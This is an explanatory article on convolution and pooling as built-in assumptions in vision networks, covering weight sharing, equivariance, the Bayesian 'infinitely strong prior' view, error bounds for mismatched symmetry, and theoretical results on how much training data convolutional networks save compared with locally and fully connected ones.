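# Convolution and pooling as strong inductive priors, and where they make vision models underperform

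## Convolution, pooling and inductive bias

A convolutional neural network is a neural network for data on a grid, mainly images. It slides small filters across the image, applying the same filter at every position. Each filter is a grid of numbers, for example three by three, that responds strongly to one local pattern, such as a vertical edge. Most convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which replace each small neighbourhood of responses with a single value, such as the largest.

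Convolution and pooling build three assumptions about images into a network: useful features are local, a feature worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, and a feature's exact position matters little. These assumptions are a form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it sees data. Every learner needs an inductive bias because many different rules fit any finite set of examples. A network learns from fewer examples when its bias matches the task, but it may learn the task badly or not at all when the bias doesn't match.

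### From a full weight matrix to a small filter

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each unit in a layer computes one number. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (also called a bias, in a different sense from inductive bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on a set of examples. In a feed-forward network, the computation runs once from input to output, with no feedback to earlier layers.

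In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, every unit has its own weight for every input, so the weights form a matrix with one row per unit and one column per input. Feeding the layer an image means unrolling the pixels into a long list, which discards the information about which pixels were neighbours. The matrix also grows quickly with image size. A layer that maps a 1000×1000 greyscale photograph to a grid of the same size needs 10¹² weights.

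A convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix in which most entries are zero and the rest repeat a few shared values. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives this using a layer that maps a signal of eight samples to eight units. With full connections, the matrix has 64 free weights. The first constraint is that shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount. If the input is 1 at sample *k* and zero elsewhere, the output is column *k* of the matrix. Moving the 1 to the next sample must therefore produce the same column moved down one row. So the matrix must be constant along each diagonal, which leaves 15 weights, one for each offset between input and output from −7 to 7. The second constraint is that each unit depends only on the sample at its own position and the two beside it, which leaves three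 weights. The matrix still has 64 entries, but 42 are zero and the other 22 repeat those three weights.

The same reasoning in two dimensions gives the formula for one output unit. Let X be the image, K the filter, and H(i, j) the output at row i and column j, before the nonlinear function:

H(i, j) = u + Σ K(a, b) · X(i + a, j + b), summed over all a and b from −Δ to Δ

Here u is the constant and Δ is how far the filter reaches in each direction, so the filter has (2Δ+1)² weights, or 9 for a 3×3 window and 25 for a 5×5 one. K does not depend on the position (i, j), so the filter uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. Strictly, this operation is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. Deep-learning software omits the flip because it makes no difference when the weights are learned.

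Each filter detects one pattern, so a layer has many filters. Each produces a grid of responses called a feature map, and these maps are the channels of the layer's output. A filter in the next layer sums over all of those channels within its window.

The savings from the two restrictions are easiest to see in an example layer. Its input is a 28×28 greyscale image, with a border of zeros added so that the layer's six feature maps are also 28×28. It has 6 × 784 = 4,704 output units.

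| Layer | Weights per unit | Who shares them | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 784 | nobody | 4,704 × 784 = 3,687,936 |
| Locally connected, 5×5 windows | 25 | nobody | 4,704 × 25 = 117,600 |
| Convolutional, 5×5 filters | 25 | all 784 units of a map | 6 × 25 = 150 |

The locally connected layer in the middle row keeps the small windows but has separate weights at each position. Comparing the rows shows that locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 31, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of 784. Sharing reduces the number of values that training has to determine, but not the amount of arithmetic. The convolutional layer still performs 117,600 multiplications per image, because it applies each of its 150 weights at 784 positions. *Convolutional Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), describes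 the zero weights outside each window and the sharing as an infinitely strong prior, since no amount of data can undo them.

A small experiment isolates the effect of assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* trains a convolutional network of 61,706 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28×28 pictures of clothes, and reaches 89 to 90 percent accuracy on images outside the training set. The experimenters then applied one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions to every image and trained the same network from scratch. Accuracy fell to about 86 percent. A fully connected network with 203,530 parameters scores about 87 percent, and the shuffle does not affect it, because reordering the inputs only reorders the columns of its first weight matrix. The convolutional network's drop is modest and the dataset is easy, but the shuffle removed no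 information from the images. It only separated pixels that belong together, which was enough to eliminate the convolutional network's advantage over the fully connected one.

### Equivariance and invariance

The rule that produced the filter, that shifting the input shifts the output with it, is called translation equivariance. Translation invariance instead means that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. If T is a shift and f is the network or layer, equivariance means f(Tx) = T f(x), and invariance means f(Tx) = f(x).

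A one-dimensional signal of eight samples, containing a bump two samples wide, illustrates both convolution and pooling. The convolution filter subtracts each sample's left neighbour from it, so its response is positive where the signal rises and negative where it falls. Max pooling can then take the maximum of each successive pair of responses or of the whole row.

| Input | Filter response | Maximum of each pair | Overall maximum |
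|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 5 0 −5 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 | 5 |
| 0 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 (moved by one) | 0 0 0 5 0 −5 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 | 5 |
| 0 0 0 0 5 5 0 0 (moved by two) | 0 0 0 0 5 0 −5 0 | 0 0 5 0 | 5 |

The filter response is equivariant because its pattern moves exactly as far as the bump does, so it shows where the signal rises. The overall maximum is invariant, so it shows that the signal rises somewhere but not where. The maximum of each pair is partly invariant. It stayed the same when the bump moved one step to the right, then changed at the second step. Moving the bump one step to the left instead would have changed it immediately, because the response would have landed in a different pair.

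A linear layer is translation equivariant if and only if it is a convolution. Weiler states this theorem for feature maps with any number of channels in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*. The proof assumes an unbounded grid. Real images have edges, so equivariance holds exactly only away from the border.

### Pooling, stride and receptive field

The right-hand columns of the table show pooling. A pooling unit summarises a neighbourhood of values in one feature map as a single value, the maximum in max pooling or the mean in average pooling. It has no weights to learn. In Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's example of max pooling over windows three units wide, shifting the input by one pixel changes every value entering the pooling stage but only half of the pooled values. They say this helps in face detection, where a network needs to find an eye on the left and an eye on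 the right but doesn't need their exact pixel locations. Classifiers often end with global pooling, which reduces each feature map to one number and so discards position altogether.

Pooling usually makes the map smaller as well. The step from one window to the next is the stride, and a stride of 2 halves the number of rows and columns. Convolutions can have a stride too. The product of all the strides in a network is its output stride, the factor by which the final feature map is coarser than the image. One of the textbook's example networks reduces a 256×256 image to a 16×16 map with two pooling stages of stride 4, giving an output stride of 16.

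The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. In the first layer, this is the filter's window. Deeper units have larger receptive fields because each of their inputs already summarises a neighbourhood of the image. With filters three pixels wide and a stride of 1, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. With a stride of 2 in the first layer, it reaches 7 pixels after only two layers.

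A coarse final map does little harm in classification, where the network returns one label for the whole image. It is a bigger problem in dense prediction, which needs an output at every pixel. Examples are segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class like road or sky, and depth estimation, which gives each pixel's distance from the camera. A convolutional network can produce a segmentation directly as a stack of maps, one per class, that give the probability of each pixel belonging to that class. With an output stride of 16, however, the final map has 256 positions for the 65,536 pixels of a 256×256 image, so the network has to recover the missing detail or produce a coarse output.

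### Where the design came from

The alternation of filtering and pooling goes back to neuroscience. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that responded strongly to a bar of light at a particular angle and place, and hardly at all to other patterns. They sorted these into simple and complex cells. A simple cell behaves roughly like a weighted sum over a small patch of the visual field, much like a convolutional unit. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains that complex cells prefer similar patterns but, when shown stripes, respond strongly over a wide range of positions of the light and dark bands.

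Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this picture into a working network. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, alternated layers of "S-cells", named after simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", named after complex cells. All the S-cells in a plane had the same input weights, applied at different positions on the input, and a C-cell responded strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its area did. The Neocognitron learned without labels. For each image, the training procedure selected the S-cells with the strongest responses, strengthened their input connections, and copied the change to every other cell in the same plane. After training, each pattern in Fukushima's simulation excited a single cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared on the input. Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, but kept it as a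 sketch of the main flow of information.

Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept this architecture and trained it on labelled examples with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that read zip code digits on US mail. LeCun and colleagues constrained the network because they argued that a fully connected one powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalise from the available examples. They also argued that a feature detector that helps in one part of a digit probably helps in others, partly because the positions of strokes vary in handwriting. They placed an averaging layer after each layer of filters, reasoning that higher-level features need less precise locations.

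The finished network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, about one for every 38 connections. LeCun and colleagues trained it on 9,840 digits, 7,291 of them handwritten and the rest printed. The 30 training passes took about three days on a workstation. The error rate was 1.1 percent on the training digits and 3.4 percent on 2,707 new ones. They did not report results for a fully connected network trained on the same digits, so the results show that the constrained design worked but not how much each constraint contributed. The group's later network, LeNet, was used commercially to read bank checks in the 1990s. The deep learning boom began in 2012, when a much larger convolutional network won the ImageNet object recognition contest.

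### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) presents the vision transformer, which assumes less about images than a convolutional network does. It applies the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image into square patches, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches becomes a sequence of 196. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by the same learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to the patch's place in the sequence. The layers that follow alternate two operations. In self-attention, each patch's new vector is a weighted average of vectors from all the patches, with weights computed from the patches' contents, so a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer. A small fully connected network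 then processes each patch's vector separately, with the same weights for every patch. Some of the convolutional bias therefore remains. The first step is itself a convolution whose stride equals its filter width, and it treats the pixels within a patch as a unit and all patches alike. But the position embeddings allow the network to handle the same patch differently in different places, and they begin training with no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn this from the images.

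## A network's architecture as an infinitely strong prior

Choosing a convolutional layer fixes most of its weight matrix before training begins, regardless of the data. In *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) describe this choice in Bayesian terms and use that description to work out when convolution and pooling should cause underfitting, which means a high error even on the training data because the model cannot represent or find the right function.

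### The argument from priors

A prior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters that expresses which values the modeller finds reasonable before seeing data. A weak prior, such as a bell curve with a large variance, lets the data move the parameters more or less freely. A strong prior, such as a bell curve with a small variance, has more influence on their final values. An infinitely strong prior gives some values zero probability. No evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the data, so the result is still zero.

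An example with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ², and the data are n noisy measurements of the weight, each with noise variance 1. The best estimate is the average measurement multiplied by nτ²/(nτ² + 1). The table gives this multiplier, which is 1 when the estimate depends only on the data and 0 when it depends only on the prior.

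| Prior variance τ² | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 (strong) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0 (infinitely strong) | 0 | 0 |

If the true weight is not zero, a hundred times more data overcomes the strong prior, but the infinitely strong prior keeps the estimate at zero no matter how much data there is.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe a convolutional network as a fully connected one with an infinitely strong prior over its weights. This prior gives zero probability to any weights that break locality or weight sharing, and pooling adds the requirement that each unit be invariant to small translations. Building a network this way would waste an enormous amount of computation, but the comparison lets them treat an architecture's assumptions like any other prior. They help only if they are reasonably accurate, and the network can underfit if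 they are false for the task.

To find a corner where two edges meet at a particular angle, a network has to know the edges' positions well enough to check that they meet, so pooling every feature can raise the training error. Some architectures therefore pool only some channels. Convolution's assumption of locality may be wrong when the answer depends on combining information from very distant parts of the image. Weight sharing can also be wrong. In photographs cropped to centre on a face, the useful features are eyebrows at the top and a chin at the bottom, so there is little reason to look for the same features in both places.

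The argument also implies that benchmarks should compare the statistical performance of convolutional networks only with that of other convolutional networks. A fully connected network, which the pixel shuffle described earlier does not affect, has to learn from data the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network. The vision transformer is hard to classify under this rule because it has some of that structure built in and has to learn the rest.

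This argument, from Section 9.4 of the book, is based only on definitions. The section reports no experiments and doesn't estimate how wrong an assumption must be before it hurts performance.

### Error from the restriction and error from limited data

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, define a model's performance error as the sum of an approximation error and a generalisation error. The approximation error is the error of the best function the model can represent, measured on the whole data distribution. The generalisation error is the largest gap, over all the functions the model can represent, between the true average loss and the average loss on the n training examples. Restricting a model cannot lower the approximation error, because it only removes functions. It tends to lower the generalisation error, because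 fewer functions remain that could fit the sample by luck. Only the generalisation error shrinks as n grows.

It follows that a false assumption can be worth making for a while. Take P positions in an image, and suppose that the ideal value of some weight differs a little from position to position, with variance V around the mean. At each position there are n measurements with noise variance s². A locally connected network corresponds to estimating each value separately, with an expected squared error of s²/n. A convolutional network corresponds to pooling all nP measurements into one shared estimate. That estimate has much less noise, s²/(nP), but it misses the differences between positions, which adds V:

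separate: s²/n  shared: V + s²/(nP)

The shared estimate has the lower error as long as V + s²/(nP) < s²/n, which rearranges to

n < s²(1 − 1/P)/V

With s² = 1, P = 16 and V = 0.01, the crossover falls at 0.9375/0.01 = 93.75, or about 94 measurements per position.

| Measurements per position | Error of separate estimates | Error of one shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0163 |
| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0113 |
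| 94 | 0.0106 | 0.0107 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |

With 10 measurements per position, the false assumption cuts the error by a factor of six. With 1,000, it makes the error ten times larger, and the ratio keeps growing with more measurements because the error with sharing can never fall below V. The crossover is inversely proportional to V. If V were a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, sharing would be more accurate up to about 9,400 measurements per position, and if the positions didn't differ at all, it would always be more accurate. The number of positions hardly matters, since going from 16 to infinitely many only moves the crossover from 94 to 100 measurements per position.

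The example is far simpler than a network, whose weights interact and whose training examples do not measure any one weight directly. Theorems on sample complexity, the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given error, apply the same analysis to actual networks. The example also shows that there are options between sharing and not sharing. If V is known, an estimate that pulls each separate value partway towards the common mean has an error of about 0.0057 at the crossover, roughly half that of either extreme. This estimate uses a strong prior that data can override, unlike the infinitely strong prior in convolution.

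### When shifted copies need different answers

For a classifier, the counterpart of V is disagreement among labels. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a lower bound on the error of a classifier whose built-in symmetry does not match the task. Their bound covers any group of transformations, and shifts are one case. Take an image x together with all its shifted copies, a set known as the orbit of x. A translation-invariant classifier gives every member of the orbit the same label. It does best by choosing the label that carries the most probability, and it must then be wrong on all the others. Wang and colleagues call the probability of those others the total dissent of the orbit, and the classifier's error is at least the total dissent summed over all orbits:

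error ≥ Σ over orbits of [ min over labels y of P(copies in the orbit whose true label is not y) ]

The bound is tight if the classifier can represent any function that respects the symmetry.

Suppose every image in a task shows the same mark, and the correct label is A if the mark is on the left and B if it is on the right. A translation-invariant classifier must give all these images the same label, so if 70 percent have the mark on the left, its lowest possible error is 30 percent, from always predicting A. More training data would not lower this error, whereas a classifier that could use position would need only a few examples to make no errors. Most tasks mix images like these with a share c of images whose label does not depend on position. If m is the share of the position-dependent images that have the majority label, a translation-invariant classifier's error is at least (1 − c)(1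 − m). With c = 0.8 and m = 0.7, this is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent.

Wang and colleagues checked this formula on an artificial task of labelling points in a square, using 1,000 training points and a network invariant to horizontal shifts. Across 30 combinations of c and m, the trained network's error stayed within 3 percentage points of the bound.

Real images seldom contain exact copies, so a mismatched invariance can reduce accuracy less than the theory predicts for exact copies. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror flips to read printed digits. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so if the two were exact copies, the network could get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, and at most 90 percent of all digits. It got 63 percent of the 6s, 76 percent of the 9s and 92.5 percent overall, compared with 95, 96 and 96.6 percent for an ordinary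 convolutional network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the invariant network exceeded these limits because in some fonts a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6.

For tasks whose answer is a number, the bound is the variance of the correct answer over the orbit, averaged over all orbits. This is the V of the crossover example. If a translation-invariant network is asked for an object's horizontal position, as a fraction of the image width, the best it can do is always answer with the average. If the object is equally likely to be anywhere, the network's mean squared error is at least 1/12, or about 0.083. Networks for dense prediction are equivariant instead of invariant, and their error is at least the variance of the correct outputs after each is shifted back by the amount its input moved. In experiments with random functions, using rotations instead of shifts, trained networks came within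 0.2 percent of both bounds. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

The assumption can still hurt performance when the bound is zero, because the bound counts only transformed copies that occur in the data with conflicting answers. In what Wang and colleagues call extrinsic equivariance, the transformed copies never occur. In one of their examples, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirror image of one scene was never another valid scene. A control network with mirror symmetry built in could tell left from right only by learning to use the grey shades. It succeeded in 71.5 percent of trials, against 99.5 percent for an ordinary convolutional network.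 Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found cases where extrinsic equivariance helps, so whether it helps or hurts depends on the task.

### How much symmetry to impose

The examples so far compare full symmetry with none. Petrache and Trivedi let a model respect only part of a symmetry and look for the best amount. They measure it by λ, the fraction of the transformations under which every function the model can represent behaves symmetrically. A model with λ = 1 treats all shifts alike, as a convolutional network does. For a finite set of shifts and enough data, and leaving out a term that does not depend on λ, their upper bound on the performance error has the form

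C²λ^(2/d) + C₁/√(nλ)

Here d is the dimension of the set of shifts, which is 2 for images, and C is larger when the correct answer changes more sharply with the input. The first term is the possible error from imposing a symmetry that the data lack, and the second is the error from limited data, which a larger λ reduces. With d = 2, the sum is smallest at λ = (C₁/2C²)^(2/3) · n^(−1/3), provided that this is below 1. With eight times as much data, the best amount of built-in symmetry is half as large. As in the earlier crossover, more data favours less symmetry, but here the optimum shifts gradually.

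The formula is a poor guide to practice, though. Its first term stays positive even for a task with perfect symmetry, because the bound has to cover every task whose answers change at a limited rate. For a perfectly symmetric task, full symmetry does no harm and λ = 1 is the right choice at any n. Petrache and Trivedi acknowledge that such a general result cannot be sharp, and expect bounds for particular tasks to give more meaningful optima. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) proves that when data and model share a symmetry, imposing it cannot raise the true error and may lower it. The same paper notes that without such symmetry in the data, a smaller gap between training error and true error may bring no practical gain. In its bound for image restoration, a dense task, *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry* (2026) similarly separates the penalty from imperfect data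 symmetry and the pixel grid from the network's approximation error.

A crossover need not appear within the range of data that anyone has. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compared a 16,856-parameter network that had a rotation symmetry built in with an unconstrained network of 124,512 parameters. The comparison covered 25 combinations of training set size and how badly a synthetic task violated the symmetry. The symmetric network had the lower error in 24 or 25 of them, depending on the run, although the task violated the symmetry in most of them. With no violation, the symmetric network's error fell from 0.796 to 0.438 as the data grew to 512 examples, while the unconstrained network's error rose from 1.70 to 2.25.

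The experiment's design explains most of the difference from the crossover example. The arithmetic above supposes n measurements at every position, but here the training data covered only a narrow wedge of orientations, while the test covered all of them. The unconstrained network had no measurements outside the wedge, and more data from inside it could not fill the gap. The fixed number of training updates may also have limited the larger network. The crossover therefore seems to apply to data that cover the positions on which the model will be tested. When coverage is poor, even a somewhat false assumption can work better than none.

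### From one layer to a whole network

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2016 argument concerns the weights of a single layer, and stacking layers weakens the prior considerably. They point out that units deep in a network connect indirectly to all or most of the image. The network can therefore combine information from distant pixels even when no single layer can. With three-pixel filters and a stride of 1, 112 layers are enough to span an image 224 pixels wide, and far fewer are needed with larger strides or pooling.

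Lin, Shen and Li (2022), in *On the Universal Approximation Property of Deep Fully Convolutional Neural Networks*, study networks that wrap around at the edges, so that pixels shifted off one side of the image reappear on the other, and that end with a sum or maximum over all positions. They prove that, with filters two pixels wide and two channels per layer, such networks can approximate any continuous shift-invariant function as closely as one likes, given enough layers. Filters one pixel wide are not enough. So the network as a whole is still restricted to shift-invariant functions, while locality only means that some of those functions require more layers. The theorem covers what a network can represent, not whether training would find these functions or how many examples it would take.

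This also narrows the claim about underfitting. If no training image is a shifted copy of another, some continuous shift-invariant function labels every training image correctly, even if the true rule depends on position, and a deep enough network can come close to that function. The training error can then be low, and the false assumption will cause errors only on new images. Errors on the training data are unavoidable, as in the 70/30 example, only when the set contains exact or nearly exact shifted copies. The claim about losing precise position is also limited, because the harm depends on when the network pools. Pooling the separate edges of a corner before detecting it may prevent the network from ever finding the corner, but pooling after detection removes nothing the network needs.

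The symmetry is also less exact in practice than in theory. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, and Lin and colleagues note that in a deep enough network this erodes equivariance even in the interior, so that the network can approximate functions with no shift symmetry at all. Many classifiers also flatten the last feature map into a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position. Pooling can loosen the constraint as well. *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) proves that convolutional networks without pooling can approximate a transformation of signals if and only if it is continuous and translation equivariant, but that networks with pooling can approximate any continuous map from a signal to a fixed-length list of numbers. Pooling windows that are spaced out across the image sit at fixed places,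 so in the earlier example of the bump, a shift of one step could move a response into a different window, and later layers can use that difference to detect position. Lin and colleagues' networks instead sum over all positions, which removes this information.

A strong prior on a network's weights can leave the prior over the functions it computes unchanged. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao et al., 2018) shows this for networks whose weights have independent Gaussian priors, as the number of channels grows without limit. The distribution over the network's outputs then depends only on how the outputs for each pair of images vary together. Without pooling, this distribution is the same whether the weights are shared across positions or separate at each one. Sharing changes only how responses at different positions vary together,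 and a final layer with an independent weight for each position discards that information. In this limit, weight sharing therefore rules out almost every setting of the weights without changing the predictions. It does change them if the network averages over positions before the final layer.

Finite networks trained by gradient descent do benefit from weight sharing. On the CIFAR-10 image classification dataset, well-tuned convolutional networks clearly outperformed their infinitely wide Bayesian counterparts, while locally connected networks, which don't share weights, showed no such advantage over theirs. Novak and colleagues conjecture that equivariance helps finite networks during training, but they did not separate this effect from other effects of the training method.

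## How much training data a correct assumption saves

A wide enough fully connected network can compute any function that a convolutional network can, by setting its weights to the zeros and repeated values described earlier. The convolutional network's advantage on images therefore can't come from representing more functions.

The number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage either. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with two, four and six layers and a range of widths. The convolutional networks were more accurate on new images at every parameter count.

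A proof that convolution saves data has to take the training method into account. Otherwise, one could train a convolutional network and copy its weights into a fully connected one, using no more examples than the convolutional network needs. The proof also has to compare the networks on the same task. Du, Wang and colleagues (2018) showed that the number of examples needed to learn a linear filter with m weights grows with m, not with the size of the image. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that the corresponding lower bound for networks without convolution covers a different class of tasks, so they set out to find a single task with a provable gap.

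### Rotated inputs

An image with d pixels is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Rotating that space replaces every pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels and preserves the distances between images, which is different from turning the picture. Li and colleagues use the fact that ordinary training of a fully connected network works equally well on images rotated this way and on the originals.

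The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If a second network receives the rotated inputs Rx and starts from the weights WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation, its first layer computes WRᵀRx = Wx, so all later layers also match those of the first network. The updates to the two weight matrices then differ only by the factor Rᵀ, so the networks still agree after every update. If the starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve, WRᵀ is as likely a starting point as W. The argument holds for stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time, with or without momentum or a penalty on large squared weights. It fails for a convolutional network because WRᵀ is generally not a convolution.

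A training method with this property cannot favour the real task over any rotated version of it, so it needs data to identify the right one. In the simplest example, one of the d inputs is +1 or −1, the others are zero, and the label is the sign of the nonzero input. The method's prediction can depend only on the inner products between the test input and the training inputs (the sums of the products of their matching entries), because these are what rotations leave unchanged. If the test input's nonzero position never appeared in training, every inner product is zero and the prediction is no better than chance. With fewer than d/2 training examples, this happens at least half the time, so the error is at least 25 percent. A 28×28 image has 784 inputs, so this bound holds for up to 391 examples. A convolutional network that sums the responses of a one-pixel-wide filter has to learn only that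 the filter's single weight is positive, which takes one example.

Li and colleagues' main task has 2d inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The label is positive if the squares of the first d inputs add up to more than the squares of the last d. A convolutional network can square its filter's responses, sum them over each half of the input and compare the sums. The number of examples it needs depends on the desired error but not on d. A fully connected network needs at least a constant times d² examples to get its error below a fixed level.

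The proof of the second bound is a counting argument. Inputs of this kind have the same distribution after any rotation, so the rotated versions of the task differ only in the rule that assigns the labels. If x and z are the two halves of the input, the rotated rules include every rule of the form "the sign of the inner product of x and Uz", where U is a d×d rotation matrix. U has d(d−1)/2 free angles, so the number of clearly different rules is at least a constant raised to the power d(d−1)/2. Picking out one rule among N takes about log₂N bits. The inputs carry no information about U and each label gives at most one bit, so the number of labels needed is at least proportional to d(d−1)/2. For an input of 784 numbers, d is 392 and U has 76,636 angles.

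These bounds leave out constants, but exact figures exist for a variant in which the network predicts a weighted sum of the squares of d inputs, with unknown weights. A convolutional network whose last layer has a separate weight for each position needs at most d examples. A fully connected network needs at least (1 − ε)·d(d+3)/2 − 1, where ε is the allowed error as a fraction of the average squared answer. With d = 784 and ε = 0.1, these bounds are 784 and 277,653 examples. The second bound holds for every method that treats rotated inputs alike, so changing the learning rate, momentum or stopping time does not avoid it.

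Adam, a popular training method that scales the step for each weight separately, does not treat rotated inputs alike, but it does treat all orderings of the pixels alike. This is why shuffling the pixels made no difference to the fully connected network in the earlier experiment, and it is enough to prove a weaker bound. Suppose the task is to tell whether the two white pixels in a row of d pixels, all black except those two, are adjacent or one pixel apart. Any method that treats all pixel orderings alike needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its average error to 25 percent, which is 79 examples for 784 pixels. After nine examples, a convolutional network makes no errors with a probability of 99 percent.

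Li and colleagues also compared trained networks on a task chosen to suit the theory. The networks had to tell whether the first colour channel of a 32×32 image had a larger sum of squares than the second. Small convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently outperformed fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

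### Separating locality from weight sharing

Li and colleagues compared networks that have both assumptions with networks that have neither. Locally connected networks have locality without weight sharing, so including them in the comparison separates the data saved by each assumption. Wang and Wu (2023) made this comparison in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, for a task with 4d input values whose answer is a product of two sums, each of differences between the squares of neighbouring inputs. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the convolutional network needs at most log²d examples, the locally connected network about d, and the fully connected network at least d².

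Wang and Wu attribute the difference to the symmetries of each training method. In their locally connected network, each window covers two inputs, which training initially treats as interchangeable. The data must therefore determine 2d binary choices, one per window. For a fully connected network, the data must determine a rotation, which has a number of angles proportional to d².

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that formulas like these have little in common with finding a cat somewhere in a photograph. In their own task, the object's position varies from image to image. Each image has k patches of d pixels, and there is one unknown pattern of d numbers, scaled to length 1. To make an example, they place either the pattern or its negative in a random patch, then add independent noise with variance σ² to every pixel.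 The label indicates whether they used the pattern or its negative.

All three networks have one hidden layer of k units and sum the units' outputs. Each unit outputs zero when its response is below a learned threshold, which helps suppress patches that contain only noise. In the convolutional and locally connected networks, each unit receives a different patch, while in the fully connected network, each unit receives all kd pixels.

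The table gives the bounds without constants and logarithmic factors, and with σ² = 1. The example has 100 patches of 25 pixels, which could be a 50×50 image cut into 5×5 squares.

| Network | Type of bound | Order | k = 100, d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | upper | k + d | 125 |
| Locally connected | lower | kd | 2,500 |
| Locally connected | upper | k(k + d) | 12,500 |
| Fully connected | lower | k²d | 250,000 |

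An upper bound is a number of examples with which some training method succeeds, and a lower bound is a number below which no method with the network's symmetry can succeed. Proving a gap requires an upper bound for the better network and a lower bound for the worse one, so weight sharing saves at least a factor of 2,500/125 = 20 here, and locality saves at least another factor of 250,000/12,500 = 20. The bounds omit constant factors, so the actual numbers of examples could be several times larger or smaller. Noisier images raise all four bounds in proportion to σ², which leaves the ratios unchanged.

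The lower bounds come from splitting the task by position. Each patch contains the pattern in only about one example in k, so m examples provide about m/k for each position. A locally connected network must learn the pattern separately at each position. Estimating d numbers under noise of variance σ² takes about σ²d examples, so m/k must be at least σ²d, and m at least σ²kd. For a fully connected network, the location of the patches is also unknown. After a rotation, the k possible signals are perpendicular directions in a space of kd dimensions, and knowing some of them barely narrows down the others. Estimating each signal takes about σ²kd examples of it, so m must be at least σ²k²d. One factor of k comes from finding the patches and the other from learning the pattern k times.

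Lahoti and colleagues derived the upper bounds by analysing two steps of gradient descent. After the first step, the filter points only slightly towards the true pattern. Its alignment, where 1 is a perfect match, is of order √((k+d)/kd), or about 0.22 in the example. That is enough for the threshold to remove most of the pure noise patches in the second step, after which the filter aligns well. Lahoti and colleagues think the k in the convolutional bound is a by-product of this analysis and expect the true order to be d. Weight sharing would then reduce the data needed by a factor of k, or 100 in the example, rather than the kd/(k+d) = 20 that the bounds guarantee.

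Both assumptions save about the same amount of data in this task, but this isn't true in general. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) describes a result by Favero and colleagues (2021) on kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. With n examples, the error falls as n^(−β), and locality changes the exponent β but translation invariance does not. A change in the exponent can matter far more than a constant factor. Halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data if β is 0.1, but only four times as much if β is 0.5.

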